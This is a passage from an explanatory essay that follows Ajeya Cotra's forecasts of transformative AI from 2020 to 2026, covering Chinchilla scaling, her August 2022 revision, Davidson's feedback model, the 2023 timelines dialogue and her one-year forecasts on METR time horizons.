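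The experts who created the MATH benchmark, including Steinhardt, had made the same mistake. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) warned that "scaling is not currently solving MATH". They thought progress would probably need new algorithms. By the start of 2025 the best score had reached 94.8%, according to Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*.

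### Was it only more computation?

The MATH score came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecasts fell due. Minerva was PaLM with further training on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out its solutions step by step, produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that the largest version also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the 2021 average was 57%. Minerva needed no new paradigm and no significant advances in model design or training. Google's announcement noted a common belief that such problems would require those advances, or possibly "a more profound paradigm shift". The MMLU score came from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model published in March 2022.

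In the comments on Cotra's August 2022 revision, one reader disputed her new argument that AI could speed up its own development by taking over researchers' work. He said both results had combined massive computation with fairly simple and mostly unoriginal techniques. If computation limited progress, he argued, replacing the researchers would not help much, because "the computers still only go as far as they go".

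He was right that the techniques were simple, but computation alone doesn't explain the scores. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. A version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters, about a third of GPT-3's size, scored only about seven points lower on MATH than the 540-billion-parameter version, and still more than three times the forecast. Much of the improvement came from better training text and better ways of using a model. But DeepMind trained over 400 models to work out how to build Chinchilla, so even this gain in knowledge took a lot of computation, much as Shulman had argued in his exchange with Yudkowsky.

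### Chinchilla and the earlier scaling law

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The computation required is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra budget should go into size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that size and data should grow equally:

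| | Best model size | Best amount of data | With 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | *N* ∝ *C*^0.73 | *D* ∝ *C*^0.27 | about 155 times the size, 6.5 times the data |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | *N* ∝ *C*^0.5 | *D* ∝ *C*^0.5 | about 32 times the size, 32 times the data |

The earlier result came from a problem with the training schedule. Developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments they make to a model's parameters during training, and this works best if the reduction ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and judged short runs partly by looking at long runs before they had finished. An unfinished run looks worse than one designed to end at that point, so this biased the trade-off towards larger models. Many of their models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

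Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average score was already above what Steinhardt's forecasters expected for June 2023.

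This was only one comparison at large scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later tried to replicate the work and disputed the very narrow error margins on one of the three methods behind the rule. The other two methods also gave nearly equal growth in model size and data. The rule of thumb is now about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

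### Later dates or earlier dates?

Cotra's calculation bases the size of the model on the size of the brain. If that size stays fixed, Chinchilla's rule increases the computation needed to train transformative AI. For example, GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the new rule, a model of that size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes about twelve times as much computation.

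Cotra had based her exponent of 0.8, for the growth of data with model size, largely on the earlier scaling law. The new result implies an exponent of about 1. Between GPT-3's size and her brain-sized model of 3×10¹⁴ parameters, the change in exponent alone multiplies the data by

$$\left(\frac{3\times10^{14}}{1.75\times10^{11}}\right)^{0.2} \approx 4.4$$

Under her 2020 assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms, the share of the required computation that a developer could afford doubled slightly more than once a year. A factor of 4.4 therefore delays the date by about two years.

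If the target is a level of performance instead of a model size, transformative AI takes less compute and the forecast date moves earlier. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on the same compute budget, so a developer could match Gopher with less compute. The saving should grow with the budget, because the two scaling rules recommend increasingly different models.

Readers of Cotra's revision argued about this in the comments. One pointed out that the old training recipe still worked as well as before, so discovering a more efficient one couldn't make anyone worse off. Another replied that the later date follows if the brain was trained roughly optimally for its size. The first reader accepted the logic but found the assumption implausible. A third explained why the assumption might fail. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more per second, so animals may have evolved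 large brains to make up for short lives. An artificial model trained on far more text might then need far fewer parameters to match a person.

The case for earlier dates seems stronger if brain size is only a rough guide to how large a network must be. If a 70-billion-parameter model can beat one four times larger, a forecaster has some reason to lower the estimate of the required size as well as raise the estimate of the required data. The later date follows from Cotra's formula, but the calculation keeps the size fixed even though training on more data changes what a network of that size can do.

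Chinchilla also suggested a different reason for delay, a shortage of training text. By the new rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one commenter cited an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion were publicly available. A developer short of text can still train a larger model on less of it, though this costs more, or use audio and video. Even so, the shortage gave some support to greghb's objection about training data.

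### What could surprise the 2020 model

Cotra's forecast assumed that models would keep improving with scale. She put 80% of her weight on anchors other than evolution, all of which supposed that something like 2020 methods would work with enough computation. If language models had stalled between 2020 and 2022, that would have been strong evidence against her forecast. They kept improving, which made her assumption a little more likely but gave her little reason to change her dates.

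Cotra's model compares a network with an insect's or a mouse's brain and gives no figure for competition mathematics, so a 50% score on MATH could not contradict it, even if the score surprised her. She counted the contest as some reason to shorten her timelines but was not sure by how much. Yudkowsky had already complained that her method made no bold predictions about the near future. Unlike the benchmark scores, Chinchilla directly replaced one of the model's inputs.

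Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner than Cotra did, thought the period had gone about as expected. In an online discussion, he credited people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who expected AGI in the second half of the 2020s. He relied on his memory of their interviews and talks, and said he didn't have the sources to hand. His view is compatible with the contest results, since a person can correctly expect scaling to keep working without foreseeing a particular score on MATH.

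Kokotajlo added that some people with thirty-year timelines, including Cotra and Christiano, had also predicted it. If people who expected AGI in the late 2020s and people who expected it around 2050 both predicted what happened in those two years, those events give little reason to prefer one date to the other. Another participant in the discussion similarly doubted that the news should count against the biological anchors timelines, and said it had mainly made him less inclined to discount the lifetime anchor in advance.

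## Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra set out her new timelines in a long online post at the start of August 2022, two years after she had finished most of the work on the report. Her views had changed gradually, a couple of people had asked about them, and she thought it was a good time to take stock; no single result had prompted the post. She attributed most of the change to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" and less to events in the world.

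### The new probabilities

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | under 8% | about 15% |
| 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| 2040 | no figure | about 50% |
| 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |

The 2020 model gave a 7.7% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, and Cotra had thought that too high. She used 2036 as a reference year because Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

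She measured the change for 2036 in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx \frac{0.538}{0.176} \approx 3.05$$

By Bayes' rule, this means she treated everything she had seen and thought of since 2020 as about three times more likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't. That is moderate evidence, enough to move someone from 50% to 75%. Her odds for 2050 rose only by a factor of 1.5, so most of the change concerned the next 15 years, and her distribution became narrower. The period over which her probability climbed from 10% to 60% had run from about 2032 to 2064 in her 2020 forecast, and now ran from about 2026 to 2050.

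The median got most of the attention. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the revision on another forum on 3 August, under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader there suggested adding the 15% probability by 2030 to the headline, so that nobody would think Cotra expected the world to be fine until 2040.

She gave seven reasons for shorter timelines, roughly in order of importance.

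### Automating AI research may be enough

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Karnofsky had described a similar path, in which automating science in effect gives the world a great many more scientists, and technology advances explosively. By 2022 Cotra thought a narrower ability would start the process almost as quickly. AI systems that did most of the research and engineering in machine learning would make AI progress many times faster, and the resulting better systems could automate the rest of science.

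She illustrated this with a simplified example in which researchers are ten years away from working out how to train an AI scientist. If at that point they acquire AI developers that make the whole field ten times faster, they need only about one year.

Cotra did not need to change the definition she had given Filan in 2021, a tenfold rise in economic growth, because her new argument was about what it would take to cause that growth. Some of the shift may still come from counting an earlier event, since the AI developers exist before the AI scientist. In her example, this accounts for one of the ten years, and faster research accounts for the other nine.

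Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so Cotra lowered her estimate of the model size required. In her formula, a bigger model does more computation per second and needs more training examples, so training compute rises with roughly the 1.8th power of size. A model a tenth as large would take about 1/63 as much compute, and on the 2020 trends it would be affordable about five years earlier. Cotra didn't say how much smaller she expected the model to be. She thanked Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, among others, for discussions of this point.

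The reader who had objected that computation, more than labour, limits AI research conceded that people are a bottleneck in designing hardware and in writing the specialised algorithms for very large training runs. But companies keep much of that work private, so an AI has less of it to learn from. Another reader expected AI systems to find some improvements by trying many small changes, but doubted that small changes would lead all the way to automated science.

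Both objections count against the factor of ten, which Cotra had chosen for illustration. Her argument requires only a much smaller speedup. If AI developers doubled the speed of the field, the ten years would shrink to five. The argument fails if a shortage of computation limits research so much that extra labour hardly helps, and nobody in the discussion had measurements that could settle this.

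### Learning new skills efficiently may be unnecessary

The 2020 report used long horizons mainly because Cotra believed a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Developers might have to train it on many separate skills, such as hard video games or new kinds of mathematics, and each skill would count as a single example lasting hours. This raised her median effective horizon length to several hours.

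Two years later she had seen little evidence that anyone could do such training cheaply. Some people cited GPT-3's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Cotra replied that a bilingual person who sees two sentences translated from English into French also grasps the task at once, so the model was not learning anything that takes a human long to learn. Others cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. She answered that it spent those hours learning facts that a person works out in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds, such as which way the paddle moves. One reader thought this comparison unfair because a person has years of experience with moving objects that the program lacks.

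Cotra described results that would change her mind, such as a model that trains on many video games and then learns to play a new one decently in a few hours, or one that does well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a human meets in a lifetime. Her method yielded few predictions about the near future, but it implied that cheap training of this kind would not appear soon, and she thought this had held up.

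So Cotra kept her view of how hard the ability was to train but changed her mind about whether the first transformative models would need it. A model that only has to speed up AI development can study far more code than any person reads. As sources of training data, Cotra listed public code, companies' internal code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes and specially made teaching material. She also thought finished code shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that led to it. Programmers divide their work into small modules, which suits training on short tasks, and AI systems can try many small changes to a learning algorithm and keep the ones that work. Coding tools were already improving faster than tools for other technical fields.

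In the model, this moves weight from the medium and long horizons to the short one. The median medium-horizon run takes about 3,000 times as much compute as the median short-horizon run, which corresponds to a difference of roughly ten years. No other single change in the post could move the median forecast as far. Cotra credited Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo with helping her see what short-horizon training might look like. She still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated the research.

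### The GPT-N anchor

Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis had a typical horizon of 32 seconds, compared with about one second for a language model, so it implied considerably more training compute than a scaled-up GPT-3 would need. In 2022 she gave significant weight to the possibility that transformative AI needs only about as much compute as training a language model of roughly brain size.

Under Cotra's hypothesis, developers could train a text predictor and then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, as long as this took orders of magnitude less data than the original training. She thought this was the most likely way for the hypothesis to come true.

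Dividing the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP by 32 gives about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Under the 2020 assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms, the short-horizon run becomes affordable around 2037 and the GPT-N run around 2032.

Cotra said she had already thought of this possibility in 2020, but gave it more weight once the lower bar had made short horizons more plausible in general. Her case for the GPT-N anchor therefore depends partly on her first two reasons, and is weaker for a reader who rejects them.

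The commenter who had raised the shortage of public text pointed out that the median model in the 2020 report already needed about 22 trillion examples. Another commenter replied that researchers had only just begun to treat data as the bottleneck and that he would be surprised if the shortage still seemed important in 2025.

### Spending and research that respond to AI's success

Cotra admitted that she had not put much thought into the 2020 report's trend lines for algorithms, hardware and spending. A better model would estimate how much progress a given investment in research produces and then forecast the investment. If AI products make money, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms than the historical trend implies, and progress will speed up. Systems that are not yet transformative might also do part of the research, which would add more research effort than companies could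 get by hiring people.

This can speed up all three trends in the affordability formula. The acceleration begins earlier than in the argument about automating AI research, because systems need only be useful to start it.

Cotra thanked Shulman for raising the point and Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, for the research that developed it. Davidson was building a model of how investment and partial automation feed back into AI progress, which he called a compute-centric framework. Scott Alexander writes that Cotra moved her estimate to 2040 partly because she read this framework and found it convincing (excerpted on *Ajeya Cotra*, a page of excerpts about her).

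Cotra did not list the existing rate of algorithmic progress among her corrections. A reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, because he had heard that newer data suggested one year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander later judged this assumption to be the forecast's worst mistake, so her 2022 revision made the dates earlier without correcting the largest error.

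### Two years of results

Cotra's next two reasons came from watching the field. The first, that scaling had not failed, could not have changed her forecast much. She had already given the scaling premise 80%, and the other 20% contributed almost nothing to her probability for 2036, so complete certainty about scaling would have raised that probability only from 15% to about 19%.

The second was the surprisingly high scores on MATH and MMLU. She joked that her method left her asking how well a mouse would code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. She would have deferred to professional forecasters on particular tests, so when progress outpaced their forecasts, she had to give that some weight. She acknowledged that the right adjustment might be larger than the one she had made.

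### A tenfold correction to the price of computation

Cotra had estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She now thought this was too low by a factor of nearly ten, for three reasons that multiply together:

- She had used the V100, an Nvidia chip that was already being replaced. Its successor, the A100, did about 2.5 times as much for the money.
- Large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price she had assumed.
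- Developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed, where she had assumed a third. That is another factor of 1.5.

In her model, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years. A tenfold gain is 3.32 doublings, so hardware progress alone would take

$$2.5 \times \log_2 10 \approx 8.3 \text{ years}$$

to deliver it. Measurements in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* support a figure of about this size. A tenfold improvement takes 7.6 years for chips doing 16-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind common in AI training, and 9.8 years for the top chips.

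The forecast date moves by much less than eight years, because developers don't rely on cheaper hardware alone. Spending also doubles every two and a half years in the model, and better algorithms halve the requirement about every three. Together these give

$$\frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.13 \text{ doublings a year}$$

and the correction of nearly tenfold is worth a little under three years. Chinchilla works in the opposite direction, and Cotra counted it as a reason for later dates. In her formula it costs about two years. The approximate year in which each median training run becomes affordable is then:

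| Training run | 2020 inputs | With cheaper computation | With Chinchilla as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 2044 | 2046 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2034 | 2036 |
| GPT-N | 2032 | 2029 | 2031 |

These dates leave out the faster trends that Cotra expected from AI's commercial success, but they show why she could put the price correction last. The price correction and Chinchilla together move each date by about a year, while moving from one row to the next changes the date by five or ten years. Most of the ten-year shift in her median must have come from her reasons for favouring the lower rows and the feedback from investment.

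### Arguments, observations and corrections

| Reason, in her order | What it changes in the model | Kind | People she thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | Smaller model, shorter horizon | Argument | Shulman, Christiano |
| Efficient learning may be unnecessary | Shorter horizon | Argument, with some support from coding tools | Shulman, Kokotajlo |
| GPT-N anchor | Adds a cheaper hypothesis | Argument | None |
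| Spending and research respond to AI | Faster trends | Argument | Shulman, Davidson |
| Scaling has not failed | More confidence in the 80% premise | Observation | None |
| Some benchmarks moved fast | No specific input | Observation | None |
| Price of computation | Starting point about ten times higher | Correction | None |

The four reasons Cotra ranked highest are all arguments that someone could have made in 2020. This fits her remark about thinking and talking. Yudkowsky is not among the people she thanked by name.

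### Reasons for later dates

Besides Chinchilla, Cotra gave two reasons for lengthening her timelines. A stock market fall had hit technology companies hard, which made her slightly less confident that anyone would spend a billion dollars on a single training run by 2025. She was also surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models. Either the models were less impressive than she had thought, or turning a capable model into economic value was harder.

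When a reader asked Cotra what she had expected to see, she mentioned assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, seemed to. Another reader suggested that the models were good enough but that companies such as Google feared the harm and bad publicity a release might cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, and its success made this reason for delay much weaker.

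Cotra considered the reasons for later dates much weaker than those for earlier ones. One commenter thought she had left out a stronger reason for later dates, government regulation. He pointed out that AI depends on chip factories, which are expensive and easy for states to control, and that governments had quickly imposed drastic restrictions during the pandemic. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, any forecast that ignored it would look bad in hindsight. Cotra had said in the 2020 report that she did not try to model outside events that might halt research, so her dates are best read as assuming that no such event occurs.

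### Claims about short timelines that she still rejected

Cotra clarified that she had not adopted other views held by many people who expected AI soon. She did not expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI systems far more general or deeper thinkers. This surprised one reader; the ability to automate AI development seemed to him a central example of such a core, since a system with that ability can acquire many others much more easily.

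Cotra disagreed, replying that coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work and that later models would take over more parts and harder ones. She thought this expansion might be rapid, but she did not picture a long period in which little happens "until something snaps into place". A third participant distinguished discovering a new core of intelligence from gradually improving the ones researchers already had. The reader was right that Cotra's new argument gave one ability special importance, but his point doesn't show that the ability must arrive suddenly. Her forecast requires the ability to arrive, whether suddenly or gradually.

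She also doubted that a few unforeseeable insights would drive progress. She expected the first transformative models to look much like those of 2022, only larger and with many small improvements. They might well be combined with other known techniques, such as the search used by AlphaGo or retrieving stored text. She was more confident of this because her timelines were shorter, which left less time for the field to change direction.

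Cotra also expected transformative AI to be expensive. She guessed that there was about a 15% chance that the training run would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that the developer would be a company worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology company. A laboratory that was small in 2022 could still succeed if it grew first. Under the spending assumptions in her 2020 report, the largest training run would reach $10 billion in about 2033. Her new probabilities imply a chance of around 25% that transformative AI exists by then, which is higher than the 15% she gave to a training run costing less than $10 billion. She must therefore have expected spending to rise faster than the 2020 report had assumed.

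Cotra was sceptical of a "point of no return", a moment, some years before transformative AI, after which nobody can prevent a disaster. She wasn't sure what people meant by it. It seemed to her that changing course would get steadily harder, but that drastic measures such as shutting down all the data centres would remain possible until late. When one reader proposed that the first hugely popular AI application would mark the point, she answered that people could still do plenty after that, including research on alignment.

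### Do her probabilities fall too steeply after 2040?

Several readers worked out the yearly probabilities that the new figures implied. The last column below gives the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier.

| Period | Percentage points a year | Chance per year if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | about 2.5 | about 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | about 1.3 | about 1.4% |
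| 2030–2036 | about 3.3 | about 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | about 3.8 | about 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | about 1 | about 2.2% |

One reader objected to the drop in yearly probability after 2040. Her figures implied that someone who reached 2040 without transformative AI should see only a 20% chance of it arriving in the next ten years, and he would have put the chance much higher.

Cotra conceded that the numbers might shift with more reflection, but she defended their general shape. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started from a low level. While that continued, each year would bring much more computation than the last and a good chance of success. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find further increases difficult. The reader agreed that growth would slow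 at some point but replied that Cotra would have to be very sure it would slow right around 2040. Uncertainty about the timing should spread the decline in the yearly chance of success over many years.

He seems to be right about that. In her 2020 model, spending keeps doubling until about 2050. A footnote in the post gives a better defence. If her reasons for expecting AI fairly soon turned out to be wrong, she would fall back on simple, slow-moving estimates. Reaching 2040 without transformative AI would be evidence that they were wrong. This can justify a decline after 2040, though hardly one this sudden.

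The dip between 2026 and 2030 was harder to defend, and readers suggested moving the 10% mark from 2026 to about 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, but added that such intuitions change from day to day. The early figures are therefore much less firm than they look in a table.

### The biases she named

Cotra called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and thought messy psychology explained much of the difference between people's figures. She suspected she was revising her forecast too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier judgement look bad and she might get more credit if the original forecast turned out to be right.

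Cotra also saw pressures towards shorter timelines. Most of her friends took short timelines for granted and had built careers on AI risk that such timelines helped to justify. Her own choices since 2020 looked better on her new view. For two years people had told her that her timelines were too long, and hardly anyone had said they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would have said so. She admitted being less curious about those sceptics than she should have been, and spending most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moves fast. The revision may have brought her close to the median view among the people she spent most time with, though she thought she might still expect AI later than they did.

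In the comments on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a reader took this suspicion further. He asked why Cotra's revision, if it came mainly from thinking and conversation, went in the same direction as the mood around her, and he suggested that social pressure might have influenced the 2020 date too. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less, since only one study of algorithmic progress had been available to her and her other inputs were mostly reasonable. The reader answered that the 2022 post lists several reasonable changes that would have produced an earlier date, so she had more freedom in 2020 than Alexander allowed. He acknowledged that the theory is very hard to disprove, and that she had revised her forecast before ChatGPT caused the biggest change of mood.

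Cotra doubted that the revision would change much in practice. Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI risk than it could find good grants for. She expected the main effect to be that she would be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

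## Later forecasts by Cotra and Karnofsky, 2023 to 2026

Cotra and Karnofsky both gave much earlier dates from 2023 to 2026. Cotra also stopped basing her forecasts on the size of the brain, and she changed the event she was forecasting several times, so her later dates aren't directly comparable with her earlier forecasts of 2050 and 2040.

### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up research

In Cotra's 2020 calculation, chips, spending and algorithms improve at rates that do not depend on what AI can already do. Tom Davidson's model, which had already influenced her 2022 revision and which Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, drops this assumption. It works as a loop:

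1. The largest training run of the day has a certain effective compute, meaning its physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of human cognitive tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research.
3. AI's work adds to that of human researchers, so chips and algorithms improve faster. Companies also spend more, because AI is worth more to them.
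4. The next training run is therefore bigger than the old trends imply, and AI can perform a larger share of the tasks.

With this loop, the median is 2043 instead of the 2053 from Cotra's model. Thirty years of progress at Cotra's rates, from 2023 to 2053, must fit into twenty, so progress must average one and a half times her rates. At her rates, about 1.13 doublings a year, affordable computation would double about 23 times by 2043. The loop must add another 11 doublings, a factor of more than 2,000.

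Davidson's model came out two months after ChatGPT, so its publication date alone doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy was willing to publish short timelines before they became respectable. In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) asked in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* for evidence that the foundation had put its money or reputation behind shorter timelines before ChatGPT. A commenter who had done much of the engineering for Davidson's model replied that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest. According to this commenter, Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking how robust the results were, and had an almost final version well before ChatGPT. Another commenter added that a large organisation could hardly have noticed the change of mood and produced such a polished report in two months.

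This is one participant's memory four years later, but it fits with Cotra thanking Davidson for this research in August 2022. Yudkowsky's critique also dates from December 2021. If the spreadsheet already contained the basic argument that month, Davidson had probably started working on it before the critique appeared.

### The 2023 dialogue

In November 2023 Cotra had a three-hour written discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They published it as *AI Timelines* (2023), the same title as Karnofsky's earlier post. Each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (roughly 2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

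Kokotajlo thought that training such an AI would take a few orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra supposed. He had lost much of his enthusiasm for comparisons with the human brain. He also expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of training on long ones. His example combined 100 trillion predictions of the next moment with at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If each prediction covers one second, the predictions total 10¹⁴ seconds of experience and the long tasks add no more than that, so they at most double the computation. In Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis, where a typical example lasts nine hours, training takes tens of thousands of times more computation than with one-second examples.

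Cotra replied that she now agreed with him on both points. She thought the question about training compute was how many more jumps as large as the one from GPT-N to GPT-N.5 would be needed. When she wrote her report, she had seen a language model trained on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering, as one possibility among several, but it now looked to her like the default. She called this change the biggest adjustment in her updated timelines. That surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the biggest was the acceleration in Davidson's model. Her 2022 post included both among its reasons, so the disagreement is about their relative size.

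This was a larger retreat from biological anchors than the 2022 revision, in which the GPT-N anchor still took its scale from the brain. Counting jumps between language models requires no estimate of how many synapses a person has. It does require a judgement about how far the present models fall short, and here Cotra was more pessimistic than Kokotajlo for several reasons:

- Models were still poor at learning new things from their prompts, and she did not see this improving much. She thought transformative AI could do without a human level of this skill, but that developers would then need more time to make it work.
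- They failed too easily in unusual or hostile situations. Computer vision had seemed good enough for self-driving cars five to ten years earlier, except in rare cases, and those cases had taken much larger models and a great deal of engineering.
- Products had come slowly. The year 2023 had brought about the level of product that she had naively pictured for 2021.

Kokotajlo accepted the last point. He had assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", and now thought he had underestimated the tedious work involved and the companies' lack of conviction. But he thought this delayed AI by a few years without changing how much computation it needed.

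Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive before growth in training compute slowed. In 2023 a company could still greatly increase its training compute by buying more of the chips on sale. Within a few years, further growth would depend on more chip factories, which take time to build even with plenty of money. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that point. Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after it, which spread her forecast over many more years.

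Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would conclude that a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If the model was basically right, he expected to agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If it was wrong, he knew of no other clear path to AGI and defaulted to long timescales. Given these odds, his median of 40 years implies he thought AI would probably take longer than that if the model was wrong.

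Cotra named the people whose views in 2020 she now considered more correct than her own: Kokotajlo, Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Karnofsky, and three researchers who had worked on scaling at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan, Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei. She put the most weight on Shulman's opinion because he had been right most often when they disagreed. Karnofsky's published median had been ten years later than hers, so she was presumably crediting his picture of how transformative AI would come about. She did not name Yudkowsky, and she said that Moravec, his main example of a failed biological forecaster, was "looking super good right now". She thought people should always have given less than even odds to a brilliant insight that achieves intelligence with very little computation, and that events had since made this look even less likely.

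### Forecasts for a single year

Cotra's forecasts from late 2024 onwards are easier to score because many had deadlines within a year. On 13 December 2024 she entered a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. She came third among more than 400 participants, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

Cotra had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she had sent in her answers. Her worst error was on revenue. She predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue times twelve, would rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Her starting figure may have been too low, since a friend of hers put it nearer $6.4 billion, but correcting it would still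 have left her forecast too low. In August 2022 she had listed disappointing commercial use as a reason for later dates, and she repeated the complaint in 2023, but by the end of 2025 commercial growth had exceeded her expectations.

Cotra gave her longer-term view in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview came out in 2026 but was recorded on 20 October 2025, according to Wiblin's episode notes. She expected that in the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. She called this "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a term she took from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. She thought that within a year or two of that point, such systems might control enough robots to run the factories that make their own chips.

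She also recalled a panel the previous year where the moderator asked who thought AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. She didn't, because her timelines were somewhat longer. Most of the other panellists then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, which made her suspect that they were imagining something much milder than AI that can do everything humans can.

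On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year. She had by then moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one of her forecasts was for METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record for software tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for some recent acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15.

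Cotra predicted that Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on 37 benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169, exactly in line with the existing trend. She expected AI revenue of $110 billion. She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by December, including planning a child's birthday party for twenty guests and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A second list gave five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do, including planning a wedding for a hundred guests and writing from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. She expected to be right about roughly four of the five tasks on each list.

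Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She would count it as almost fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at more than three quarters of its previous rate. In January she thought that progress would basically stop if a company tried this. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top experts in every field by the end of the year, mostly because full automation might come by the middle of the year and progress might then speed up dramatically.

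### The March 2026 correction

Cotra revised her time-horizon forecast in less than two months. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer thought it very plausible that agents would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that their time horizon would be more than 100 hours.

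That requires three more doublings in ten months, or about one every three months. The horizon had more than doubled in the two and a half months between the two Claude models, so Cotra was assuming slower growth than the latest jump. But the size of that jump was uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few very long tasks and the researchers had often guessed how long those would take a person. Cotra put more trust in a simpler count: of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model could solve 14 at least some of the time.

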